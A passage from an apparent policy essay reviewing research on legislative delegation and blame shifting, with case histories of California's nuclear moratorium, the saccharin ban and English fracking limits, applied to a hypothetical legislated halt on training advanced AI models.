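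If legislators delegate to escape angry voters, we might expect them to delegate most on subjects that voters follow closely. Lavertu tested this using 247 of the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran had coded, sorted into 19 policy issues. He measured attention with Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. He classed an issue as low-attention if its median score from 1947 to 2004 was zero, as it was for transport, agriculture and banking.

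Lavertu found the reverse of what a simple blame theory predicts. In his draft, an average of 36 per cent of a law's provisions delegated authority on low-attention issues, compared with 25 per cent on high-attention issues. When he controlled for divided government and how close the House vote was, the gap grew to just over 12 percentage points, which the draft describes as 48 per cent more delegating provisions on low-attention issues. The published version, *For fear of popular politics?* (Lavertu 2015), describes the difference as 48 per cent fewer on high-attention issues. The draft's wording fits its averages better, because a drop from 36 to 25 is about 31 per cent.

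A defender of the blame theory could reply that attention makes buck-passing more visible. Journalists already following an issue may report that Congress has left the painful part to an agency, and voters may then blame their representatives for the agency's decision. In the simple model of credit and blame, attention would increase both C, the blame for an open vote, and c, the share of blame that a legislator keeps after delegating. If c rose enough, delegation would stop being worthwhile when legislators had the most blame to avoid.

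This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. More delegation on a closely watched issue would count as blame avoidance, and less delegation would count as evidence that voters would recognize the attempt to avoid blame. To make a prediction, a blame theorist has to say in advance how much voters will notice. The reply also weakens the case for a halt by standard, because journalists would probably closely follow a law that could stop the largest AI companies.

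The gap also depends partly on 27 laws on the economy as a whole. These laws are in the high-attention group, and on average only 7 per cent of their provisions delegated. Without them, the average for high-attention issues rises to about 29 per cent and the gap falls from 11 points to 7. However, Lavertu reports that a finer measure of an issue's typical level of attention predicts delegation better when he removes both these laws and those on defence.

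A bigger problem is that the pattern comes almost entirely from lasting differences between issues, and issues such as transport and taxation differ in many ways besides how often people mention them to pollsters. When Lavertu compared laws on the same issue, the level of attention around the time a law passed made no clear difference to how much the law delegated. Divided government had no clear effect in his analysis either, even though he used Epstein and O'Halloran's data.

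Lavertu favours an explanation based on Moe's work, in which organised groups think ahead about where they will have the most influence. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the bill passed, so it could prepare to lobby the agencies that would write the rules. A lobbyist for consumers expected public outrage to help less at the agencies than in Congress. Companies may prefer a vague law if they expect the public to lose interest, but may want Congress to settle the details if they expect the public to keep watching.

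The blame theory fit the evidence better when Congress was divided. Among laws on high-attention issues that passed the House by a close vote, those that had drawn more public attention in the three years before passage tended to delegate more. In the 2015 version, Lavertu concludes that fear of public attention may lead legislators to delegate if they disagree strongly enough, but that they usually don't disagree that strongly. A bill to halt AI could easily be an exception. This suggests that blame would matter in such a case, but the evidence comes from 146 laws, none of them about AI, and the draft calls its causal explanation speculation.

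### Telling the motives apart

The motives are hard to separate because they can all apply to the same decision. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of airline safety, which requires technical knowledge. Congress and the president want roughly the same thing, and accidents make an agency's failures easy to see. They add that politicians get little credit when planes fly safely but face intense scrutiny when something goes wrong. So legislators have good reason to fear blame even on an issue that seems well suited to experts.

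Deciding whether an advanced AI model is safe to train would be similar. It would be technical and uncertain, and refusing permission would be very costly for the developer. If Congress gave the decision to an agency, that alone would tell us almost nothing about why. The explanations differ more in the conditions and the kind of agency they predict:

| Reason to delegate | When legislators should delegate most | What kind of agency they should prefer |
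|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame | A decision will anger voters, who will blame the agency | One that voters will hold responsible |
| Using expertise | The subject is technical or changes quickly | One with specialist staff |
| Saving the cost of detail | Committee bargaining would be slow or wasteful | One that shares the current majority's aims |
| Binding successors | The current majority expects to lose power | One that later politicians can't easily control |
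| Keeping influence | Constituents will want help or exemptions | One that individual members can pressure |

Legislators can have several of these motives at once, and different members of the same majority can have different ones. Williams (2000), in *Congressional Abdication, Legal Theory, and Deliberative Democracy*, thinks partial explanations are about the best we can hope for. He also sees no strong reason to believe that Congress can fool voters by delegating, since voters who dislike the practice can elect someone else. But Aranson and colleagues pointed out that voters may struggle to tell why legislators delegated. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz cite theoretical work by Stuart Jordan and Justin Fox in which this uncertainty lets legislators get away with delegating for bad reasons.

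A 2021 dispute over evictions shows how hard it can be to infer a motive even when the events are public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, had banned many evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. In June, the Supreme Court left the ban in place, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that extending it beyond July would require new legislation. Congress failed to agree on a bill. *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?* (Walters and Ash, 2023) recounts how congressional leaders then said no bill was needed and urged the White House to extend the ban. It did, and the Court struck down the new ban.

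Legislators wanted an agency to continue a halt that Congress would not enact. This looks like blame avoidance, but the leaders may have been willing to vote for the halt openly and lacked the votes. To tell which, we would need to know whether any members who opposed a bill privately wanted the agency to act.

Walters and Ash also ran a much broader test, comparing the laws passed by American state legislatures with state supreme court decisions on the nondelegation doctrine. This doctrine bars legislatures from giving away too much of their lawmaking power, and its supporters often argue that enforcing it would make legislators take responsibility for hard choices. On some measures, enforcement led legislatures to delegate less, but it explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in delegation. There was also some evidence that enforcement led legislatures to write vaguer laws.

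The small effect suggests that courts can't easily force legislators to make hard choices themselves, but it doesn't show why legislators delegate. Those who wanted to avoid blame might have switched to vague wording, while those who needed an agency's expertise might have kept delegating as before and hoped that the courts would not object.

Researchers could learn more from choices where the explanations make different predictions. If legislatures delegated hospital closures, which are simple but unpopular, and kept the technical task of dividing up radio frequencies for themselves, blame avoidance would explain delegation better than the need for expertise.

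Votes on two versions of the same measure would be even more useful, particularly if one version made a painful decision openly and the other left it to an agency. If blame mattered most, members facing close elections should be more likely than retiring members to reject the first version and support the second. If expertise mattered most, the difference between the two votes should depend much more on how much members trusted the agency's knowledge than on an approaching election.

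Members' behaviour after the agency's decision would also be evidence of why they delegated. A member who wanted to avoid blame would have reason to denounce an unpopular decision, and one who wanted expert judgment would have reason to defend it. A member who wanted influence might say little in public while asking the agency for an exemption, so researchers would need the agency's correspondence as well as the voting record.

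## Do voters blame politicians less when someone else decides?

Delegation protects legislators from blame only if people then hold someone else responsible. Researchers have tested this with laboratory games, survey experiments and counts of newspaper criticism. Delegation shifted most of the blame in the simplest game, but its effects were weaker and less consistent in more realistic tests.

### A game with 20 points

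Bartling and Fischbacher (2008), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Call the players the leader, the deputy and the two recipients. The game has three steps:

1. The leader can choose a fair split, which gives everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gives the leader and the deputy 9 each and the recipients 1 each. Or the leader can leave the choice to the deputy.
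2. If the leader delegates, the deputy has to choose one of the same two splits.
3. One recipient, drawn at random, can give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players, in any combination.

The instructions never used words such as "fair" or "punish". Recipients said in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the researchers could compare the same people's reactions across situations.

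When the leader chose the unfair split, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from the leader. When the leader delegated and the deputy chose the same split, they took 1.31 from the leader and 3.96 from the deputy. Leaders seem to have expected this. When recipients could not punish, 6 of 35 leaders (17 per cent) delegated, compared with 20 of 36 (56 per cent) when they could. Delegating also earned leaders the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with less than 5 for choosing either split directly.

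The deputy had no expertise, saved the leader no time and shared the leader's financial interests. The experiment therefore rules out most other reasons for delegating, which is very hard to do in studies of real legislatures.

The leader still received some punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher explain this with a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's choice raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose recipients initially expected a 30 per cent chance of an unfair split. If the leader delegates to a deputy who is 40 per cent likely to choose it, the leader has raised the probability by 10 points. If the deputy then chooses it, the deputy has raised the probability by another 60 points. The leader is responsible for 10/70 of the result, or about 14 per cent, and the deputy for the rest. They found that this measure predicted punishment better than measures based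 only on the outcome or on the players' intentions.

If voters judged responsibility by this measure, delegating would protect legislators only when the agency's decision was really in doubt. With a halt by standard, it might not be. Suppose a halt had a 10 per cent chance of happening before Congress passed a safety test, and a 95 per cent chance afterwards because everyone knew that developers would fail. If the agency then ordered the halt, Congress would account for 85 of the 90 points by which the probability had risen, and the agency for only five.

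Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated the punishment game online with American students. Recipients again punished whoever made the choice, but they punished less overall and the difference was smaller:

| Who chose the unfair split | Leader lost, Zurich | Deputy lost, Zurich | Leader lost, online | Deputy lost, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4.27 | 0.75 | 1.96 | 0.64 |
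| The deputy, after the leader delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

Only 12 per cent of the online leaders delegated, about the same as when recipients could not punish. They had less reason to delegate, because a leader who openly chose the unfair split kept about 7 of the 9 points, while delegating was worth only about 5.6 on average, since most deputies chose the fair split. So people may shift blame to a delegate, yet assign too little blame overall to make delegation worthwhile.

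### When the agency has no real choice

These games may not measure blame. Hill objects in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (2015) that researchers had not checked whether the players thought an unequal split was wrong. Recipients might have taken points from the richer players just to make the result more equal. But this wouldn't explain why, after delegation, they took so much more from the deputy than from the leader when both had 9 points.

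Hill asked people about blame directly, using short stories in which a legislature either brought about a bad outcome itself or delegated to an agency. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less for delegating than for acting itself, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

Hill also cites an earlier game with a similar result, in which the deputy could choose only between two unfair splits. Recipients took less from leaders who delegated than from those who chose an unfair split themselves. They also took more from the powerless deputy when the leader delegated than when the leader chose.

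Bartling and Fischbacher's measure would not predict this, because if the agency can't change the outcome, the legislature has already raised the probability of that outcome to 100 per cent and should get all the blame. People apparently also care about who acts last. This would help a legislator who votes for a safety test she knows developers will fail, since voters might still partly blame the officials who announce the result.

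But relying on this in an election would be risky, because a rival could keep telling voters that the agency had no choice. Hill's participants read a story with no rival candidate.

### Potholes in Normaltown

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, studied a more ordinary problem. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown and showed them photographs of dangerously neglected streets. Participants then read one of three descriptions of who managed the repairs, or no description at all, with 250 people in each group. Finally, they rated how much the local politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100:

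| Who managed street repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| A unit of local government staff | 76.4 |
| A private company under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |

Delegating to local government staff reduced blame by about 4 points compared with politicians managing the work themselves (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8), but didn't reduce it compared with giving no information. Hiring a private company made no statistically clear difference in either comparison. The clearest lesson for politicians may be to avoid appearing to run the repairs personally.

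This effect is far smaller than in the games. The share of blame that a delegator keeps, called c in the simple model of credit and blame, was about 0.31 in Zurich, 0.51 in the online version and 0.95 in Normaltown. These figures are only roughly comparable, because points in a game and ratings in a survey are not votes. James and colleagues think that even a modest reduction in blame could help politicians, since people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or vote in protest.

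The Normaltown politicians also delegated less than a legislature would in a halt by standard. They still paid for the repairs out of taxes, so participants could reasonably blame them for setting too small a budget. An agency that ran a safety test would make the unpopular decision itself, so more of the blame might shift to it.

*A cross-cultural replication of "Citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did reduce blame of politicians. Delegation typically had weaker effects in the two East Asian samples, which the researchers had predicted on the basis of cultural differences.

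The disagreement about private companies may have to do with what people think of them. James and colleagues cite a poll in which 40 per cent of people were concerned about private companies being involved in public services, and 27 per cent were concerned about charities and voluntary organisations. People who dislike the delegate may blame politicians for choosing it. An AI safety agency might therefore protect legislators less if voters thought it was incompetent or too close to the industry.

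### Newspaper coverage of two European crises

Survey experiments measure blame right after people read who was responsible, but in real disputes politicians and journalists argue about responsibility for months. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2023) examines how those arguments changed after European Union (EU) governments delegated more of two unpopular policies. It uses 424 statements of blame from 348 articles in seven newspapers from Germany, France, Austria and Britain.

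They distinguish two ways delegation can help a government. It can shift blame, so that the amount of criticism stays about the same but is directed at someone else, or it can obscure blame, so that there is less criticism of anyone. They expected agents to attract more of the blame if they were independent of the governments. They also expected a policy to attract less criticism overall if the agent was outside the governments' own apparatus, such as a private company or a foreign state.

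The first case was the rescue of indebted countries that used the euro. In 2010, governments relied mainly on rescue funds that they controlled. In 2012, the independent European Central Bank took on a larger role with a programme for buying government bonds. The number of statements of blame fell slightly, from 112 in the year after the first change to 89 in the year after the second. But the share aimed at governments fell from 62 to 34 per cent, while the central bank's share rose from 8 to 43 per cent. Some government politicians also blamed the bank. Germany's finance minister reportedly criticised it for endangering its own independence.

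In the second case, EU governments first relied on Frontex, the EU's border agency, to control migration across the Mediterranean, and later on the Libyan coast guard. Statements of blame fell from 164 to 59. The share aimed at governments was similar in both periods, at 38 and then 31 per cent, so the number blaming them fell by roughly 70 per cent. Newspapers still reported that migrants were suffering, but more often described this as happening in Libya.

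Both policies also became less urgent over time, which could have reduced criticism whoever was in charge. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that this should have affected both cases in the same way, but the number of statements fell sharply only in one and the governments' share fell only in the other. This weakens the objection, but the two crises may have eased at different rates. The central bank was also doing something new and controversial in 2012, so critics of the new programme would naturally have named the bank.

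These statements also come from newspapers, and most were presumably made by people who follow politics closely. They show that an independent agency can become the main target in a public argument, but not how many voters changed their minds about the governments.

Delegating to an AI safety agency would probably shift blame to the agency more than it would hide who was responsible, because stopping a well-known company's next model would be major news. Legislators could hide responsibility more easily if the statute left the test for stopping a model to a private or foreign standards body that reporters rarely covered, but the company would still have good reason to draw attention to that body.

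### Bank bailouts and the case against blame shifting

Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, tested whether delegation protects support for governing parties. In a conjoint experiment, 1,724 people in Germany chose between made-up political parties whose features varied at random. Each profile listed nine features, including whether the party was in government, whether national or EU authorities supervised the banks, and how much taxpayers had paid to rescue failing banks. If delegation shields governments, a bailout should have reduced a governing party's support by less when the EU supervised the banks.

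The experiment found no evidence that EU supervision protected governing parties after a bailout. On average, they did slightly worse under EU supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported margins of error suggests that supervision could still have prevented up to about a quarter of the loss in support, or more than half when the comparison covers only cases in which the EU had sole responsibility.

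The draft also seems to overstate how much bailouts hurt governing parties. It gives a loss of 12 to 18 per cent, but the tables behind this appear to report raw probit coefficients, which must be converted into probabilities. The coefficients for the main test, 0.12 and 0.14, would correspond to a drop of at most about 5 percentage points in the probability of choosing a party.

Participants also may not have blamed the government for the bailout. Opposition parties lost support after a bailout too, by some estimates more than governing parties did. Participants may have reacted against politicians in general, or some may have welcomed the rescue. In either case, the government would have had little blame to pass to the EU. Sadeh and colleagues also describe Germany as an unlikely place to find an effect, because it already had an independent national bank regulator.

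A revision three months later, *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025), reaches a different conclusion. It argues that governments can shift blame for a bank rescue to the EU, but only where the public already blames them for the rescue. It predicts that this especially helps left-wing governments, whereas the January draft found that EU supervision made a bailout more politically damaging for them. Because the result changed so much between drafts, it is weak evidence for either side.

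Politicians may also do better to accept blame than to pass it on. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) used survey experiments to compare elected executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis with those who blamed others. Those who accepted responsibility kept more public support, in both invented and real crises, because people thought better of their leadership.

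This experiment compared what politicians say after a crisis, so it doesn't show whether delegating beforehand would have helped. It suggests that a legislator who delegates and then denounces the agency could make things worse for herself. But members of Congress may have less to gain from accepting blame than a mayor or a president, because taking responsibility can make an executive look like a leader, while for one of 535 legislators it mostly draws attention to her vote.

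### Does credit move as easily as blame?

Argenton and colleagues also tested whether delegation shifts credit, by running the 20-point game with rewards in place of punishment. Recipients could give the leader and the deputy a combined total of up to seven extra points, without giving up any of their own. They gave the leader an average of 3.24 points for choosing the fair split, but only 2.13 if the leader delegated and the deputy chose it.

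Taken at face value, these results make delegation attractive, because a leader who delegated kept about 66 per cent of the credit, compared with 51 per cent of the blame in the online punishment game. However, recipients also gave points to people who had done nothing to earn them. When the leader chose the fair split, the deputy still received 2.05 points.

Argenton and colleagues suggest treating 1.91 points as a normal gift and counting only the excess as credit, though they call this choice speculative. On that measure, leaders earned 1.33 points of credit for choosing fairly and 0.22 when they delegated, so delegating left them with only about 17 per cent of the credit. We can adjust the punishment figures similarly by subtracting the 0.64 points that a deputy lost when the leader made the unfair choice. Leaders who delegated then kept about 27 per cent of the blame. Whether they lost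 more credit than blame therefore depends on how the figures are adjusted, and nobody knows the correct adjustment.

*Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* reports a German survey experiment in which 2,277 people judged mayors and the local units that provided public services. Participants held the units highly responsible whether services got better or worse. They held mayors less responsible overall, but more responsible when services improved than when they got worse. If this is typical, politicians have more reason to delegate, because they can still get a fair amount of credit when a delegated service goes well.

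Participants in that experiment were also more willing to punish than to reward, as negativity bias would predict. A mayor can point to cleaner streets, but the benefits of halting AI would be hard to see, so legislators might get little credit for it however they wrote the law.

### From a failed service to a deliberate ban

None of these experiments tested a ban on a technology, which differs from a service failure such as potholes. Nobody wants potholes, so voters only have to decide whom to blame. A halt to AI would be deliberate, and some voters would welcome it. A legislator who told opponents of the halt that the agency was responsible would also be disclaiming credit for it among supporters.

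The 20-point game is closer to a ban in that somebody deliberately chooses an outcome that hurts others. But the leader and the deputy profit from the unfair split, so recipients may have been punishing greed. Legislators and officials who stopped a company from training a model would usually gain nothing personally, so people might blame them less to begin with, or at least accept that they had acted in good faith.

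Another difference is that developers could take some of the blame for failing the test. That would probably depend on whether voters think a competent company could have passed.

How much blame shifts to an agency should also depend on whether people think legislators kept control, but the evidence is mixed. Hill's participants blamed a legislature less even when the agency was powerless, while Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues expect an agent to attract more blame when it is independent. Both could be right if people first blame whoever announced the decision and ask who controlled it only when someone gives them a reason to. In a long public fight over AI, the companies and rival candidates would give them plenty of reasons. Legislators would then be safer from blame if the agency could plausibly have approved the model.

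Voters also have to know that somebody else made the decision. They could easily see an agency reject a famous company's application, but a halt imposed through a standard might never lead to a rejection, because developers who knew they could not meet the standard might not apply. There would then be no refusal to report, and the statute would be the most visible cause of the halt.

A formula that stopped training automatically would have a similar problem. In one version of the reward game, leaders could leave the choice to a die instead of a deputy. They received about as much credit when the die produced the fair split as when they chose it themselves (2.76 points compared with 3.01, a difference that was not statistically significant). This result is about credit, not blame, but it suggests that people don't hold a mechanism responsible as they would a person. An automatic rule might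 therefore leave more of the blame with the legislators who wrote it.

Party loyalty could matter more than any of this. James and colleagues cite research by Malhotra and Kuo, which found that party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party for the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If a president's appointee ran the AI agency, voters from the other party might blame the appointee for a halt, while the president's supporters looked for someone else to blame. Delegation would then give legislators in the president's party less protection from the other party's voters, who might blame the whole party.

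The experiments also provide little evidence about how the people with the most to lose would assign blame. The participants were students and members of the public who spent a few minutes on the question. Even if delegation led people like these to shift most of the blame away from legislators, AI companies might still blame legislators almost as much, because they would know how each one had voted.

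Finally, legislators can be blamed for failing to stop something. Fornerod, Weissmueller and colleagues, in *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control*, surveyed 1,652 Swiss citizens about why people blame public institutions for crises that private companies cause, and found that blame depends partly on how much control people think the institution had. An agency with the power to refuse an AI model would appear to have a great deal of control, so people would probably blame it if it approved a model that then caused a disaster. That would give its officials their own reason to refuse, and legislators who wanted a halt might get one without voting for it.

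## What happened when technical conditions stopped a technology?

People in an experiment judge a decision within minutes, but a real halt can outlast several governments. In four well-documented cases, governments stopped a technology, or tried to, because it failed a technical condition. The cases are new nuclear plants in California, the sweetener saccharin, fracking in England, and fracking in New York. Fracking means pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release gas.

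Legislators wrote the conditions on nuclear power and saccharin into statutes. Ministers set the limit on fracking in England, and successive governors controlled the review that delayed fracking in New York. The fracking cases are therefore better evidence of how executives handle blame than of why legislatures delegate.

### Nuclear power in California

In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, a citizens' initiative that would have allowed nuclear plants only under two conditions. Congress would have had to remove the $560 million cap on compensation for a nuclear accident, and the state legislature would have had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that reactor safety systems worked and that the waste could be stored safely. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), if neither condition had been met, no new plant could have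 been started after June 1979 and the existing ones would have closed by June 1987.

Supporters presented the initiative as a safety law, while opponents called it a thinly disguised moratorium. Supporters argued that nuclear experts disagreed so sharply that elected officials should decide how much risk to accept. A legislator who feared blame would have hated this arrangement, because every member would have had to cast a recorded vote on whether nuclear power was safe, and just over a third of either chamber could have shut down working power stations.

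On 2 June, six days before the vote, three milder bills became law. One barred new nuclear plants until a state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a technology for reprocessing spent fuel. Another required the same kind of finding about the disposal of high-level waste, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Plants already running or substantially built were exempt.

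The bills moved the safety judgment almost entirely away from legislators. A federal agency had to approve the technology, and a state commission had to find that the agency had done so. Legislators could only reject the commission's finding, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's record of a 1979 court case. Congress later used a similar arrangement to close military bases: a commission's list takes effect unless Congress votes it down.

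Most utilities supported the bills, hoping to ward off Proposition 15, according to the Online Archive of California. They had reason to expect the conditions to stop them for a long time, because reprocessing was still at the planning stage. That summer, Environmental Law Reporter pointed out that the new laws could end nuclear expansion in California, which was one of the initiative's goals.

Voters then rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. With nearly all the votes counted, The Michigan Daily's *Cal. nixes nuclear control* (1976) reported 3,756,231 against and 1,848,518 in favour. Governor Edmund Brown had taken no position on the initiative, but he credited it for the success of the three laws he had just signed, which he called the toughest ever passed.

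Proposition 15 and the milder bills differed in more than form, so their outcomes don't show that a technical condition can succeed where an open ban fails. Proposition 15 threatened plants that were already supplying electricity, and its opponents had about $7 million to spend against its supporters' $1 million. Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15* attributes the defeat to voters seeing the initiative as too drastic, after a campaign that stressed higher costs and lost jobs if existing plants closed. The company was an interested party, but the explanation is plausible. The milder bills might have passed just as easily if they had banned new plants outright.

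The threat of the initiative also made inaction worse for both legislators and utilities. In the simple model of credit and blame, worse consequences from inaction make both open and delegated votes easier to pass. So the utilities' support is weak evidence that delegation by itself can gain an industry's support.

The conditions first stopped a specific project in 1978. San Diego Gas & Electric had spent $100 million planning Sundesert, a pair of reactors in the desert near Blythe. The commission found that neither reprocessing nor waste disposal met the legal test. When three utilities asked it to reconsider, it refused and described its finding as advisory, "for the benefit of the Legislature, not a final order", according to a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In effect, the commission handed the decision back to the legislature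 that had delegated it.

Many legislators blamed the commission anyway. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quotes a scientist at the utility who remembered a "lynch mob" mentality in the legislature, and reports that some members tried and failed to abolish the commission. Blame theory predicts this, although the angriest members in 1978 may have been those who had opposed the conditions in 1976.

Legislators also had a chance to overrule the commission, but in May 1978 a legislative committee voted nine to four against a bill to exempt Sundesert, according to Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* (1978). Most legislators therefore never had to vote on the project. Critics of Sundesert also doubted that its sponsors could afford it and objected to a plan to charge customers in advance, so the committee had reasons unrelated to waste for rejecting the exemption.

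Brown's opponent in that year's election predicted rolling blackouts. Brown won, and the blackouts did not happen. By 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times, it was hard to find a California legislator who would publicly call nuclear power the best way to meet the state's future energy needs.

The utilities also challenged the law in court, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the condition on waste disposal. California claimed that the law had an economic purpose, because nobody could work out what a plant would cost without knowing how to dispose of its waste. The law had grown out of a campaign about safety, but it survived because the justices accepted this claim.

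The law is still in force. Neither the state commission nor the NRC has ever made the required finding on waste disposal, according to *AB 2647* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent site for the waste, and the federal government was supposed to start collecting it by 1998. Technical, legal and managerial problems have held up the programme, and a California utility can't solve them by designing a better reactor.

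In 2026, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon's bill AB 2647 would have exempted reactors with NRC-licensed designs from California's moratorium. Its supporters amended it into a study days before its first committee hearing, and opponents welcomed the change, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) announced on 30 September that he had signed the amended bill. It orders an assessment of new nuclear plants and leaves the moratorium in place. Another bill to change the conditions died in committee in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025).

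Legislators were bolder about Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear station, which generates just under 9 per cent of the electricity produced in the state. In 2022 they voted to let it run up to five years past its planned closure. People would have noticed the loss of a working station far more than they notice the absence of plants that were never built.

We can't be sure the moratorium stopped much. A halt is much easier to maintain when companies don't want to do what it forbids, and utilities across the United States largely gave up ordering reactors in the late 1970s, including in states without such a law. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer who helped negotiate the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility or independent producer has shown any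 interest in such an expensive technology.

### Saccharin and the Delaney Clause

Congress set a much blunter condition on food additives in 1958. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, no additive can be considered safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge whether the evidence shows that an additive causes cancer, but if it decides so, it must treat the additive as unsafe.

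In March 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder cancer in rats that had eaten very large amounts of it. Time reported that a person would need to drink at least 800 cans of diet soda a day to get an equivalent dose. Saccharin was by then the only artificial sweetener the FDA allowed, because the agency had banned its main rival, cyclamate, more than seven years earlier. Diet soft drinks alone were worth $1.5 billion a year. Shoppers rushed to stock up.

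FDA officials said the law gave them no choice, but this did little to protect them from ridicule. One newspaper reader accused the scientists of announcing almost gleefully that their overdosed animals had cancer. A congressman introduced a joke bill to keep saccharin on sale with a label warning buyers that it was dangerous to their rats' health.

This fits Hill's finding that people blame an agency even when it has no power to change the outcome. But angry customers also knew that Congress could change the law, and they contacted it. In some congressional offices, two out of every three letters and calls were about saccharin.

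Members quickly introduced at least half a dozen bills to save saccharin or relax the clause, but showed little interest in repealing it or writing detailed standards. A Senate aide told Time that members dreaded voting on "how much cancer is to be allowed in food". This is one of the clearest statements of the motive behind blame avoidance in the four cases, although it comes from one unnamed aide.

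The FDA retreated a little in April, proposing to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared foods and drinks, according to American Heritage's *FDA targets saccharine*. Congress went further with the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law on 23 November. It barred the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required warning labels. President Carter signed the act without comment, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Reason's *Saccharin Saga*.

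Members of Congress thus kept saccharin on the market without voting on how much cancer risk was acceptable. They voted for more research and a warning, left the Delaney Clause in place, and suspended its effect only on saccharin, the additive their constituents were angry about.

The suspension expired in May 1979, and Congress didn't renew it until June 1980, when *Public Law 96-273* (1980) extended it for another year. In between, the statute no longer stopped the FDA from acting, yet the agency never completed the ban, presumably because officials had learned that Congress would overrule them.

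Saccharin stayed on sale throughout. The FDA formally dropped its proposed ban in 1991 after new studies, and the law ending the warning on packages followed on 21 December 2000, as Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* reports. The FDA took much of the public scorn for a ban that never took effect, while Congress could take credit for preventing it.

The FDA had banned cyclamate under the same clause, and that ban lasted, so the clause's wording can't explain why the saccharin case ended differently. People who wanted a sweetener without sugar could switch to saccharin when cyclamate disappeared, but they had no substitute when the FDA moved against saccharin. The lack of a substitute may not be the whole explanation, because the evidence of harm also differed between the two sweeteners.

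The clause still applies to food additives, and in January 2025 the FDA used a parallel rule for colourings to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3. Food companies had other red dyes and about two years to change their recipes.

### Fracking in England

In England, fracking by the company Cuadrilla near Blackpool caused two small earthquakes in 2011, the larger of magnitude 2.3, and work stopped. When ministers allowed fracking to resume in December 2012, they imposed a "traffic light" system with a limit of magnitude 0.5, which is usually too weak for people to feel. If fracking caused a tremor at or above that limit, the operator had to stop pumping and check the well before continuing.

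The limit only paused fracking, since the operator could normally start again after 18 hours. But when Cuadrilla began fracking at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool, in October 2018, it had to stop repeatedly and asked the government to raise the limit. Natascha Engel, the government's commissioner for shale gas, resigned in April 2019 after six months in the post and said that the limit amounted to a ban.

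Ministers had not presented it as one. They officially supported fracking, and the limit let them say it would go ahead only if it was safe. The industry blamed the ministers anyway, because everyone knew they could change the limit without asking Parliament. Many residents blamed both the company for the tremors and the ministers who had overruled the county council to approve the site.

In August 2019 fracking at the site caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9. The scale is logarithmic, so the ground moved roughly 250 times as much as in a tremor at the limit. On 2 November the government announced a moratorium on fracking throughout England. It cited a report in which its regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict whether fracking would cause an earthquake or how large it would be.

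Ministers could stop fracking without a new law because companies needed ministerial consent to frack. Ministers announced that they would presume against giving consent, but would reconsider if new evidence showed that fracking was safe. A general election was less than six weeks away, and their party's manifesto advertised the moratorium. By then ministers evidently expected more credit than blame for stopping fracking, so they had no reason to leave the announcement to the regulator.

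The condition for lifting the moratorium lasted less than three years. Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and ministers asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had improved. The Survey found that earthquakes caused by fracking were still difficult to forecast. On 22 September, the day the government published this finding, Liz Truss's new administration lifted the moratorium anyway. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister responsible, argued that Britain needed the gas and that the 0.5-magnitude limit on tremors was too strict.

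The opposition Labour Party then forced a vote in the House of Commons on making time for a bill to ban fracking. Conservative members had been elected on a manifesto that opposed fracking without proof of safety, but their leaders ordered them to vote against the motion. Some refused, including the former energy minister Chris Skidmore. The motion failed, but rival candidates could use the recorded vote against Conservatives in constituencies where fracking was unpopular. Truss announced her resignation the next day, mostly because of a financial crisis that followed her tax plans. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on 26 October, his second day in office.

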